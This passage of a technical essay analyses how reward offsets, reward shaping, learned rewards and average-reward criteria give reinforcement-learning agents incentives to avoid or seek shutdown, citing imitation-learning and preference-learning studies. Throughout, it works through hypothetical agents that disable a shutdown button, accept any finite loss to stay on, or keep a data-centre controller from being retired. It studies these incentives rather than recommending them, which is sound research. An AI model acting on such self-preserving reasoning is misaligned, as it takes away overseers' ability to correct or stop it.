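The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. Under certain conditions, a program can approximate the resulting values ever more closely from below, which generally isn't possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their proposal also doesn't change the ordinary shutdown problem, in which the model predicts that shutdown leads to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. In that case no probability is missing, and an offset changes the agent's preference as before.

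### Reward shaping and the terminal state

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In the standard method, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the classic result that shaping with a fixed potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

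Grześ shows that this can fail when a run ends. Most of the extra rewards cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. For a run of N steps from s₀ to s_N, what remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₀) does not change the agent's choice, because the agent cannot affect its starting state. The other term depends on where and when the run ends, which the agent can affect, so it can change the choice. In an endless process with bounded potentials, that term shrinks to zero.

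Shaping with a constant potential adds a constant offset to the reward at each step while the agent is on. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, giving both states a potential of 10 adds 9 − 10 = −1 per step, the same offset as at the start of this section. Staying on is then worth −5. If the run stops as soon as the agent switches off, switching off earns −1 once and nothing afterwards, so the agent switches off. If the shutdown state has a potential of zero instead, switching off earns 0 − 10 = −10, and staying on is better by 5, as it was without shaping. The single reward of −10 on entering the shutdown state has the same discounted value as subtracting 1 from the reward at every step from then on.

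Grześ's example has two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly picks the first exit whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero prevents this.

An earlier proposal of his, to drop the extra reward on the final move, doesn't solve the problem, because differences in potential between the states just before the exits can mislead the agent in the same way. The potential also has to be zero at any state where a time limit cuts a run short, though that state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

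Modern systems often change the shaping or rescale rewards during training, and Bahrpeyma reviews the conditions under which the classic guarantee still holds. One common way to rescale rewards is to subtract their average. This offset can change whether the agent prefers to end the run if the terminal value stays at zero.

### Why learned rewards leave the offset open

Many systems learn their reward function from human judgements. People see two short segments of behaviour and say which is better, and the algorithm fits rewards to predict their answers. The usual model adds up the rewards in each segment and converts the difference between the sums into the probability that a person will prefer one segment to the other.

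If two segments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the difference between their sums. Suppose two three-step segments have sums of 2.1 and 0.9. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that people will choose the first segment about 77% of the time. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the sums to −0.9 and −2.1, but the difference and the prediction stay the same. Both reward functions fit the data equally well, though one may lead an agent to stay on and the other to shut down.

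Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, draw this conclusion for tasks whose length can vary. They suggest that it may partly explain why researchers so often give every run a fixed length. As a partial remedy, they propose adding zero-reward steps in an absorbing state to the data after a run ends. Suppose people compare two three-step segments, and in one of them the run ends after the first step. An offset of −1 then lowers that segment's sum by 1 and the other's by 3. Because the offset no longer cancels, people's choices between the segments provide information about it.

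Their experiments simulate people who judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. From these judgements, the algorithm learns an approximation of each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. If an agent uses this function directly, by always taking the action with the highest estimated advantage, adding a constant to the function makes no difference. One can also mistake the function for a reward function and train an agent to maximise its sum.

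In the second case, small errors can determine whether the agent ever stops. Without discounting, if any loop through the states has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever and collect unlimited reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has to end the run to avoid unlimited losses. Knox and colleagues predicted that treating the function as a reward would help when this bias toward continuing or stopping matched what the task required, and hurt otherwise. They made 1,080 training runs on 90 small gridworlds, tasks in which an agent moves between squares. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction.

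In a related test on 30 gridworlds, including the steps after termination moved the highest learned value in each state part of the way to zero, where it should be. Knox and colleagues warn that even with this remedy, learning from preferences often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against termination.

Adding a constant matters less for a chatbot that receives one learned reward per response, because the reward for every possible response rises by the same amount. It would matter if a developer summed these rewards over a conversation that the model could prolong or end.

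Learning from demonstrations can also leave the constant undetermined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors. According to earlier results it cites, under a standard model of slightly random choice, observing such experts can identify their reward function up to a constant if their discount factors are known. Adding more such experts therefore doesn't determine the constant. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function fits or exactly one does, again up to a constant, and it may not be the true one.

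### Survival bias and termination bias in trained agents

Imitation learning experiments between 2018 and 2020 showed the practical effect of a wrong offset. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, and two common formulas for it are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. With either formula, a terminal state normally has a value of zero.

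*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem in an example with three states. The expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the run ends. The agent could instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move. Stepping back earns about 0, since the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99 and the positive formula, this detour is better than imitating the expert if the opening move earns more than about 2% of the final move's reward. With an optimal discriminator it earns about 63%, so the agent does better by looping.

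They then trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward and whose run ends if it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step. It still reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. The agent learned much of the task from a constant reward for staying on, so a good score on Hopper is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from its expert.

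The same formula failed on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The agent was given 600 human demonstrations, but without special treatment of terminal states it completely failed to copy the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. They add a marker to each state that records whether the run has ended, so the discriminator can classify ending as expert behavior or not. With this change, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

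In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) distinguish survival bias, in which positive rewards keep an agent from finishing, from termination bias, in which negative rewards make it end the episode as soon as it can. To illustrate survival bias, they assume a perfect discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, the agent can take a final R and finish, or alternate forever between an action worth 0 and one worth R. Finishing is worth R and alternating is worth γR/(1 − γ²). Alternating is worth more if γ is above about 0.618, as it nearly always is in practice, so the agent has no reason to finish.

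The experiments used five gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, a run ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the run even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, reaching the goal or entering a patch of lava ends the run. The table gives success rates over 20 recorded runs for each of three random seeds. In the rows marked "constant", D was fixed at 0.5.

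| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

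Agents with positive rewards carried on until the time limit. A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty, where leaving quickly and succeeding are the same thing. In GoToDoor it sent the agent to the nearest door, which Jena and colleagues say is red a quarter of the time. (Their text gives the success rate as 25% and their table as 38%.)

The learned reward for the absorbing state did worst in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues argue that this reward is the same however the episode ends, so the agent can learn that ending the episode is good without learning which ending is good. They tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

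The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the discriminator classifies an action as probably the expert's and negative otherwise. It had the best or equal best success rate in every task, but with only three seeds, its lead over the negative formula in GoToDoor may be chance. Allowing both signs also doesn't guarantee a neutral agent. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so this formula gives mostly negative rewards and agents commonly learn to end their runs early.

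*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the issue to a test for learning algorithms. An agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps, or leave early by moving from the second state to a terminal one. Every reward is 1 in the version called EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An algorithm with a fixed bias toward staying or leaving will do well on one version and badly on the other.

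The researchers trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse, so the direction of the bias depended on the implementation. An algorithm that learned from preferences ranged from expert to random performance on both versions. It compared segments of equal length in which every step had the same reward, so the comparisons gave it no information about the reward, and each agent kept the reward function set by its random starting values.

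### Robots and language models in 2026

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) corrects for the same bias in robot manipulation tasks that end on success. If the learned rewards are positive, the robot collects more reward by continuing than by finishing. The paper's method caps the learned reward and then subtracts the cap, so that every reward is negative. This offset suits a task that can end only in success. If people can also switch the robot off, and the training software gives that ending a value of zero, the same offset gives the robot a reason to get itself switched off.

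An offset can also reverse the effect of training an agent to avoid being stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train agents from emergency stops, with a reward of −1 when a supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor stepped in only when the lander descended too quickly near the ground, and an agent trained solely to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. They address this by combining the stops with an earlier policy that already captures something of the task. Suppose a stop ends the run, with zero value afterwards. At γ = 0.9, running forever without a stop is worth 0 and an immediate stop is worth −1. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1.2, so the agent would do better to provoke a stop.

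Language models show survival bias when they earn reward for each step of their reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for each sentence that is faithful to its source text and −1 for each that isn't. If more than half of a model's sentences are faithful, each further sentence adds to its expected reward. As a result, the model produced correct sentences that added no information, and the researchers penalized it for repeatedly returning to the same point.

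*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports that rewarding everything before a model's first error can increase the number of reasoning steps, and that rewarding a shorter part of the response substantially reduces it. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models trained on such step-by-step rewards often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. That paper's remedy is to subtract 0.3 from the reward when a response repeats itself without reaching the right answer.

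Penalties for each step have the opposite effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and each tool call subtracts 0.06. A model that needs 20 tool calls to answer a question then earns −0.2 even if it is certain to answer correctly, so it would do better to give up at once.

A designer can instead penalise stopping too early. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that inspects an image it has generated and then either edits it or declares it done. The reward function penalises an edit only if the edit makes the image worse, but it subtracts 0.5 when the model stops on an image that an automatic checker rejects.

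The timing of a penalty during training may also matter. Fan and colleagues' model repaired only about 21% of faulty images in up to three edits before reinforcement learning, and about 65% afterwards. If repairing an image earns a reward of 1 and an attempt carries a penalty of 0.5, trying has a negative expected reward at the first rate and a positive one at the second. A model that faces such a penalty from the start could therefore learn to stop before it has learned to make good repairs.

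*SlimSearcher* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty per tool call can bias web-search agents towards brevity, and instead rewards efficiency only in runs that reach a correct answer. It multiplies the reward for each successful run by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how the run's resource use compares with that of the successful run in the same batch that used the least. If failed runs earn nothing, a slow success always earns more than a quick failure. An agent with no chance of success then earns zero however long it continues, so it is indifferent to when it stops.

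## Long-run average reward: when shutdown is avoided, sought or ignored

An agent that maximises long-run average reward has a preference about whether it ever reaches shutdown, but not about when. If it earns a positive reward per step while on, it picks the policy with the lowest chance of ever ending in shutdown. If the reward is negative, it picks the policy with the highest chance. It can be indifferent to shutdown, but usually only when it is also indifferent to doing its job.

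### The gain of a policy that may end in shutdown

Suppose the agent earns r per step while it is on, and let h be the total probability that it ever reaches the shutdown state, whether at step 3 or at step 3 million. If it never does, its average reward is r over any number of steps. If it reaches shutdown after n steps, it has collected nr in total, and its average over T steps is nr/T, which goes to zero as T grows. A run avoids shutdown with probability 1 − h, so the gain is

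(1 − h)r.

With r = 1, a policy with a 20% chance of ending in shutdown has a gain of 0.8 and one with a 50% chance has a gain of 0.5, so the agent prefers the 20% chance. With r = −1, the gains are −0.8 and −0.5, so the agent prefers the 50% chance, and it would prefer certain shutdown, with a gain of 0, to either. A reward offset c changes the gain to (1 − h)(r + c), where h is the probability of ending in shutdown, so it can reverse the preference, as it can under discounting.

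When rewards vary, the long-run average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on what it earns or loses on the way. In a process with finitely many states, an agent that follows a fixed policy eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. The policy's gain is the sum of the average rewards in these classes, each weighted by the probability of ending up there. Shutdown is a recurrent class with an average of zero. If a policy leads to shutdown with probability 0.3, to a routine that averages 2 with probability 0.5 and to one that averages −1 with probability 0.2, its gain is 0 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

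Under average reward, the earlier agent that loses 1 per step for ten steps and then earns 1 per step forever stays on, and it would do so even if the bad period lasted a million steps. If the rewards are reversed, so that it earns 1 per step for ten steps and then loses 1 per step forever, it has to switch off eventually to avoid a gain of −1. But it has no reason to do so right after the tenth step. Switching off after a thousand steps gives a total of −980 but a gain of 0, the same gain as switching off after the tenth.

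A constant shutdown hazard p, however small, makes h equal to 1, because the chance of surviving n steps, (1 − p)ⁿ, goes to zero as n grows. h is below 1 only if the hazard falls quickly or the agent can get somewhere the button can't affect it. For instance, if the hazard starts at 0.1 and halves after every step, the agent has about an 81% chance of never being shut down.

Only a permanent loss of reward can offset a change in h. In the earlier example, a button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 20% chance if the agent protects it. At r = 1, the gain is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.8 if it protects it. To protect the button, the agent would accept any one-off loss, or a permanent cut in its reward of up to 0.375 per step, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

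### Where indifference comes from

The agent is indifferent to shutdown if the best routine it can keep up forever averages exactly zero reward per step. For example, it might alternate between earning 1 and losing 1, or finish a job worth 10 and then idle at 0 per step. It still avoids routines with a negative average. If an offset raises the best average to even 0.001, the agent would give up any finite one-off reward to avoid shutdown.

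An average-reward agent is also indifferent if shutdown is certain whatever the agent does, for example because the chance of shutdown at each step never falls below 0.001. Every policy then has a gain of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this is true of the usual model of a task that ends, where every policy reaches a zero-reward terminal state. They call the gain "underselective" there, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between policies that a designer would want to tell apart.

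Finally, the agent is indifferent between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. As the two-state example showed, it can still prefer never to be shut down.

When shutdown is certain, or when the agent is choosing only between shutdown times, it is indifferent both to the timing and to everything it earns beforehand. Its indifference to timing is therefore less useful than it sounds. In the earlier example with a careful job worth 10, a hurried job worth 6 and the option of switching off at once, all three plans have a gain of 0 if the agent shuts down afterwards. A plan that loses a million before shutdown also has a gain of 0. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown because it has no reason to do anything, including its task.

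The agent has no reason to cooperate either. Sabotaging the button for a thousand steps before allowing shutdown also has a gain of 0, so whether the agent does this depends on how its algorithm breaks ties.

### The price of disabling the button

Suppose r = 1, the hazard is p = 0.1, and the agent can give up some reward once to reduce the hazard. Cutting it to 0.01 raises the agent's expected time switched on from 10 steps to 100. But shutdown remains certain, so the gain stays at 0 and an average-reward agent has no reason to give up even 0.001. It has no reason to refuse either, since a one-off loss doesn't lower the gain. A total-reward agent would give up as much as 90 for the same cut, and an agent with γ = 0.99 about 41.

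Cutting the hazard to zero, however, raises the gain from 0 to 1. No finite one-off loss of reward lowers the gain, so the agent would give up even a billion units of reward to do it. It would also work for any finite number of steps to disable the button, even if the hazard continued during that time. After 20 steps, it would have a 12% chance of still being on, and so a gain of 0.12. After 100 steps, the gain would be about 0.00003, which is still more than 0.

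The reason is that the gain, as a function of p, equals r at p = 0 and 0 at every positive p. An average over a fixed number of steps has no such jump. Over the first T steps the expected average is

r(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/(pT).

With r = 1 and p = 0.001, the average is 0.95 over 100 steps, 0.63 over 1,000 steps and 0.001 over a million. For any fixed T, the average stays close to 1 if the hazard is small enough, but any fixed positive hazard brings it close to 0 over a long enough run. The gain is the limit of this average as T grows with p held fixed, so a hazard of one in a billion per step has the same effect on it as one in ten.

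This is an instance of a general difference between discounted and average reward. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) note in *Beyond discounted returns* that the discounted value always varies continuously with the transition probabilities, whereas the average can jump. In their example, an agent waits in a state with reward 0 and leaves it with probability α per step. When it leaves, it enters an absorbing state with reward −1 with probability 1 − α, and otherwise one with reward 0. The average reward is −0.9 at α = 0.1 and −0.999 at α = 0.001, so it gets worse as α shrinks. But at α = 0 the agent never leaves, and the average jumps to 0, its highest possible value.

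When an agent can end up either permanently shut down or permanently out of the button's reach, it is no longer indifferent to a partial cut in the hazard, because its average reward depends on the ratio between the chances of reaching the two conditions. Suppose that at each step the agent is shut down with probability p and permanently escapes the button's reach with probability q. Then the probability of eventual shutdown is h = p/(p + q), and at r = 1 the gain is q/(p + q). If q is 0.001, cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gain from about 0.01 to about 0.09, so the agent would give up any finite one-off amount of reward for that cut. A designer can count on the agent being indifferent to partial cuts only if q or r is exactly zero.

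A similar jump complicates training. Policy gradient methods improve a policy by small adjustments, and in deep learning they usually give every action a positive probability. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, show that the gain varies continuously among such policies and can jump only where some action has probability zero. They guarantee a gain close to the best among policies that give every action a positive probability, which can be lower than the best among all policies.

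In the two-state example with r = 1, a policy that never switches off has a gain of 1. Any policy that might switch off has a gain of 0, even if the probability is only 0.0001 per step. If an algorithm considers only policies that give every action a positive probability, they all have a gain of 0, so it can't use the gain to decide how to adjust the policy. Such an agent may fail to avoid shutdown even though avoiding it would maximise its average reward.

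### Bias and Blackwell optimality

The obvious fix for an agent that ignores its task is to break ties in gain with a finer criterion, the bias. If every policy ends in shutdown, the gain subtracted from each reward is 0, so the bias equals the expected total reward before shutdown, as Dewanto and Gallagher state. More generally, Yu and Heidt (2026) observe in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that solving an undiscounted total-reward problem amounts to finding a policy with optimal bias, which is harder than finding one with optimal gain.

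Ranking policies by gain and then by bias restores the total-reward preferences. The agent prefers the careful job worth 10 to the hurried one worth 6. But with r = 1 it also prefers staying on for a thousand steps to staying on for three and, like the total-reward agent, would give up as much as 90 in reward to cut the hazard from 0.1 to 0.01. The agent again has a reason to work and a reason to resist shutdown, because both come from caring about reward earned before the end.

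For γ near 1, the discounted value is roughly gain/(1 − γ) plus bias. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) uses this relation to recast average optimality as the limit of discounted optimality. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a three-state loop in which one step in three earns a reward of 3, so the gain is 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gain contributes 100 to each, and the remaining differences are close to the states' relative values of 1, −1 and 0.

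A plan that ends in shutdown has a long-run average reward of zero, so its discounted value approaches a finite total as γ approaches 1. The value of a routine with a positive average grows without limit. For any fixed reward followed by shutdown, staying on with such a routine is therefore better once γ is close enough to 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every discount factor from some point up to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out a short proof that every finite process has one. A policy's discounted value from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. It is enough to compare policies that choose a definite action in each state. There are finitely many of these, so their ranking stops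 changing beyond some γ below 1. In the example where ten steps with reward −1 come before endless steps with reward 1, the last change is at γ ≈ 0.933, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to stay on.

Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that solving the problem at a single high discount factor may not give a Blackwell-optimal policy, because a policy can tie with a Blackwell-optimal one as optimal at that discount factor without being Blackwell-optimal itself. They define a stricter threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They prove that it is below 1 in every finite process and give an upper bound for it when the rewards and probabilities are rational.

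A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias. This removes much of the indifference described above, including some of the indifference when the average reward is zero. Suppose the agent alternates between earning 1 and losing 1, starting with the 1, and can switch off at any step. Every plan has a gain of 0. Switching off at once has a bias of 0. Alternating forever has a bias of 0.5, because the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and so averages 0.5. Taking the first reward and then switching off has a bias of 1, so the agent stays on for one step and then seeks shutdown.

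Policies with the same gain can also have the same bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a small process with two policies that have the same gain and total reward. For instance, one plan might earn 2 at once and then end, while another earns 1 on each of two steps before ending. Both have a bias of 2, but the first is worth more at every γ between 0 and 1 because its reward comes earlier, so only the first is Blackwell-optimal.

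The distinction matters when a discount factor close to 1 is used as a stand-in for average reward. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways of taking the limit. The first maximises the limit of (1 − γ) times the discounted value, which is the gain. The second, which algorithms use in practice, finds the optimal policy at each γ and lets γ approach 1, leading to a Blackwell-optimal policy.

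The two limits differ in whether the timing of shutdown matters. At r = 1, the gain is 0 whether the agent switches off after three steps or after a thousand. At γ = 0.999, the corresponding discounted values are about 3 and 632, and raising γ further widens the gap. So a designer who wants the timing not to matter can't achieve that by training an agent with a very high discount factor.

### Why many algorithms assume shutdown away

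Most average-reward algorithms estimate a single gain and measure every reward against it. This works if the best achievable gain is the same from every starting state. The two-state example with r = 1 doesn't meet this condition, because the best achievable gain is 1 from "on" and 0 from "off".

The equation that such algorithms try to solve shows what goes wrong. With deterministic transitions it reads

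g + b(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + b(s′)],

where g is the single gain, s′ is the next state and b(s) is a relative value, which says how good it is to start from s. In the off state this becomes g + b(off) = 0 + b(off), so g must be 0. In the on state, staying on gives 1 + b(on), so b(on) would have to be at least 1 + b(on), which is impossible. The equation has no solution.

If r = −1, the single-gain equation has a solution, with g = 0 and b(on) = b(off). The equation can therefore describe an agent that seeks shutdown, but not one that earns a positive reward and avoids shutdown.

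Yu and Heidt start from the classical remedy, a pair of equations that gives each state its own gain. The first sets a state's gain to the highest expected gain reachable in one step. The second is like the equation above but compares only the actions that achieve the maximum in the first. In the two-state example with r = 1, the first equation rules out switching off because it leads to a state with a gain of 0. The second then gives the on state a gain of 1.

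To avoid needing the pair, researchers usually assume that the process is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it leaves for good under every policy. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this assumption to obtain one optimal gain for all starting states, and *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a similar one typical. Grand-Clément and Petrik find such restrictions in virtually all recent algorithms for average reward. One restriction is that every policy leads to a single recurrent class, which can be computationally intractable to check even with a complete description of the process.

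When shutdown is a permanent state with zero reward, these assumptions hold only if average reward can't distinguish between policies. If some policy can keep the agent on forever, the process can end up either in shutdown, which it can't leave, or in a set of states where the agent stays on, so the assumptions fail. If no policy can, shutdown is the only recurrent class and the assumptions hold, but every policy has a gain of 0.

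Subtracting the average reward from every reward is also a reward offset, so it can change which behavior is best when runs can end. *Reward Centering*, by Naik and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

The assumption of weak communication also reflects a limit on learning. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes a process with two actions in the starting state and two absorbing end states. The process has two possible versions, which differ in which action leads to the end state with reward 1. An agent that doesn't know the version has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess.

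In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) therefore chose reset-free test tasks in which the agent could recover from its mistakes. They widened the range of a simulated ant's leg movements so that it could right itself after flipping over. As an example of an environment where recovery isn't possible, they give Hopper, the one-legged robot from the imitation experiments, which can't get up after a fall. They note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in such an environment. An agent that explores by switching itself off is in the same position, because it can't use what it learns from doing so.

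Yu and Heidt avoid the assumption by giving their algorithm a map of which states can lead to which. The algorithm divides the states into regions within which the agent can move around freely, learns the best average reward in each, and then works out whether the agent should stay in a region or leave through an exit. In the two-state example, the regions are "on", with an average of r, and "off", with an average of 0, and the only exit leads from on to off. The agent stays on if r is positive and switches off if it is negative. Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm settles on policies with optimal average reward after a finite time. When r is positive, the resulting agent would accept any finite loss to avoid permanent shutdown.

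### Many runs and a single run

The formula (1 − h)r gives the average over many runs. In any one run, the agent's long-run average is r if it never reaches shutdown and 0 if it does. With r = 1 and h = 0.5, the gain is 0.5, but each run averages either 0 or 1.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of gap in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. A reward process is ergodic, roughly, if the average along one very long run equals the average across many runs. They point out that absorbing states, such as a robot's destruction, can break this property. If the agent receives a constant nonzero reward r while on, the two long-run averages differ only if h is strictly between 0 and 1. Both are 0 if shutdown is certain and r if it is impossible.

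Their opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route is almost sure to be destroyed eventually. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The direct route still has the higher expected total for roughly the first 1,900 steps because its trips take half as long.

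The example shows why it is risky to judge a policy by a single trip, but it doesn't show a difference between the gain and the average reward in one run. Both are 0 on the direct route and 4 per step on the safe route, so an agent that maximises gain takes the safe route.

Expected average reward can differ from what a single run earns when shutdown is possible but not certain. Suppose the agent can either accept a single 50% risk of permanent shutdown and, if it survives, earn 1 per step forever, or safely earn 0.45 per step. The risky option has the higher gain, 0.5 against 0.45, although half of the runs that take it will earn nothing. Someone who runs a thousand robots may not mind this, but someone with one robot might well prefer the safe 0.45. Baumann and colleagues note that average-reward learning still takes an expectation and so doesn't solve the problem they describe.

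One remedy they review gives weight to an agent's growth rate over a single run, estimated with a geometric mean. The method is meant for rewards that multiply, as wealth does. If a designer applied a geometric mean across the runs here, any chance of shutdown would make the mean 0, because a run that ends in shutdown has an average reward of 0. The agent would then prefer earning 0.001 per step with no risk of shutdown to earning 1 per step with a one-in-a-million risk. That preference might be sensible when the risk is being destroyed by a crowd, but in a model where an operator's off switch leads to the same absorbing state, it makes the agent much more determined to stay on.

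### The case for average reward in continuing tasks

Average reward has advantages for work with no natural end, such as routing internet traffic, managing a warehouse's stock or controlling the temperature of a data centre. In their 2019 paper, Naik and colleagues argue that discounting doesn't define the best policy for a realistic agent in such tasks. An agent that must represent its policy compactly, for example with a neural network, usually can't do as well as possible in every state at once. One policy may then have a higher discounted value than another in some states and a lower value in others, and the usual definition doesn't determine which is better. Weighting states by how likely the agent is to start in them would rank the policies, but it favours states that the agent may never see again. The long-run average gives every policy a single number, so any two can be compared without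 weighting states this way.

With average reward, the designer also doesn't have to choose a discount factor. In an example from the same paper, an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or 2 after five steps, and a low discount factor makes it choose the smaller reward every time. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, when every state recurs under every policy, a policy with optimal gain is also Blackwell-optimal. Ignoring any finite stretch of time does no harm in that case, because the agent will have the chance to repeat whatever it does in that stretch.

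All of this assumes that the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts. Naik and colleagues call the conditions for this mild, and they may be for a warehouse or a data centre. But they fail when the agent can be shut down permanently, because it may never return to the states it was in before shutdown. All its useful work may then happen in a finite stretch of time.

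A data-centre controller with a positive average reward gets a higher gain by preventing its own retirement, if it can, even if that requires bad cooling for any finite period. If retirement is certain, the gain is 0 whether the controller cools the building well or lets it overheat. The designer might do better to count only the steps while the controller is on, or to model retirement as a restart, but either change alters what the agent maximises.

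## Reward averaged over the agent's lifetime, and shutdown followed by a restart

If the average leaves out the steps after shutdown, an agent prefers to stay on when its future rewards would have a higher mean than its rewards so far, whether those rewards are positive or negative. If a restart follows shutdown, the agent's preference depends on how long it is off and how much the restart reduces its reward.

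### The rule for the lifetime average

Suppose an agent has collected a total of x in t steps, so its lifetime average is x/t. It can shut down now, or it can stay on for k more steps, collect a further y and then shut down. Staying on gives an average of

(x + y)/(t + k) = [t/(t + k)] × (x/t) + [k/(t + k)] × (y/k).

This is a weighted average of the mean reward so far, x/t, and the mean reward to come, y/k. It exceeds x/t exactly when y/k does.

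Suppose the agent has averaged a reward of 5 over its first ten steps. Ten more steps at 3 would lower its lifetime average to 4, so it prefers shutdown even though those rewards are positive. If it had instead averaged −5, ten more steps at −3 would raise the average to −4, and it would prefer to stay on even though those rewards are negative. An agent that maximises total reward would make the opposite choice in both cases.

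If every reward equals r, the two means are equal and the agent is indifferent, whether r is 1 or −1. A reward offset raises both means by the same amount, so it doesn't change the agent's preference. In the earlier example, the careful job earns 10 over five steps, or 2 per step, and the hurried job earns 6 in one step, so the agent prefers the hurried job whatever the offset. But a plan to switch off before the first step has no lifetime average. The designer has to assign that plan a value, and an offset can change how the other plans compare with it.

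The agent has to compare its mean reward so far with the highest mean it can get over the next one or more steps. If the mean so far is 5 and the next two rewards are 3 and 9, the agent should stay on for both, because their mean is 6.

A single unusual reward can end the indifference at constant reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for ten steps and then loses 10 in an accident on the eleventh. Its average is now 0, and each further step at 1 raises it, so the agent wants to stay on as long as possible. It would even give up any finite amount of reward to stay on forever, since an endless run brings the average to 1 however large the loss. If it had gained 10 instead, its average would be about 1.8 and it would prefer to shut down at once, even though the rewards it could expect from staying on are the same in both cases.

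### Memory, early luck and two kinds of average

To follow this rule, the agent has to remember its total past reward and its age, so the designer has to include both in the state.

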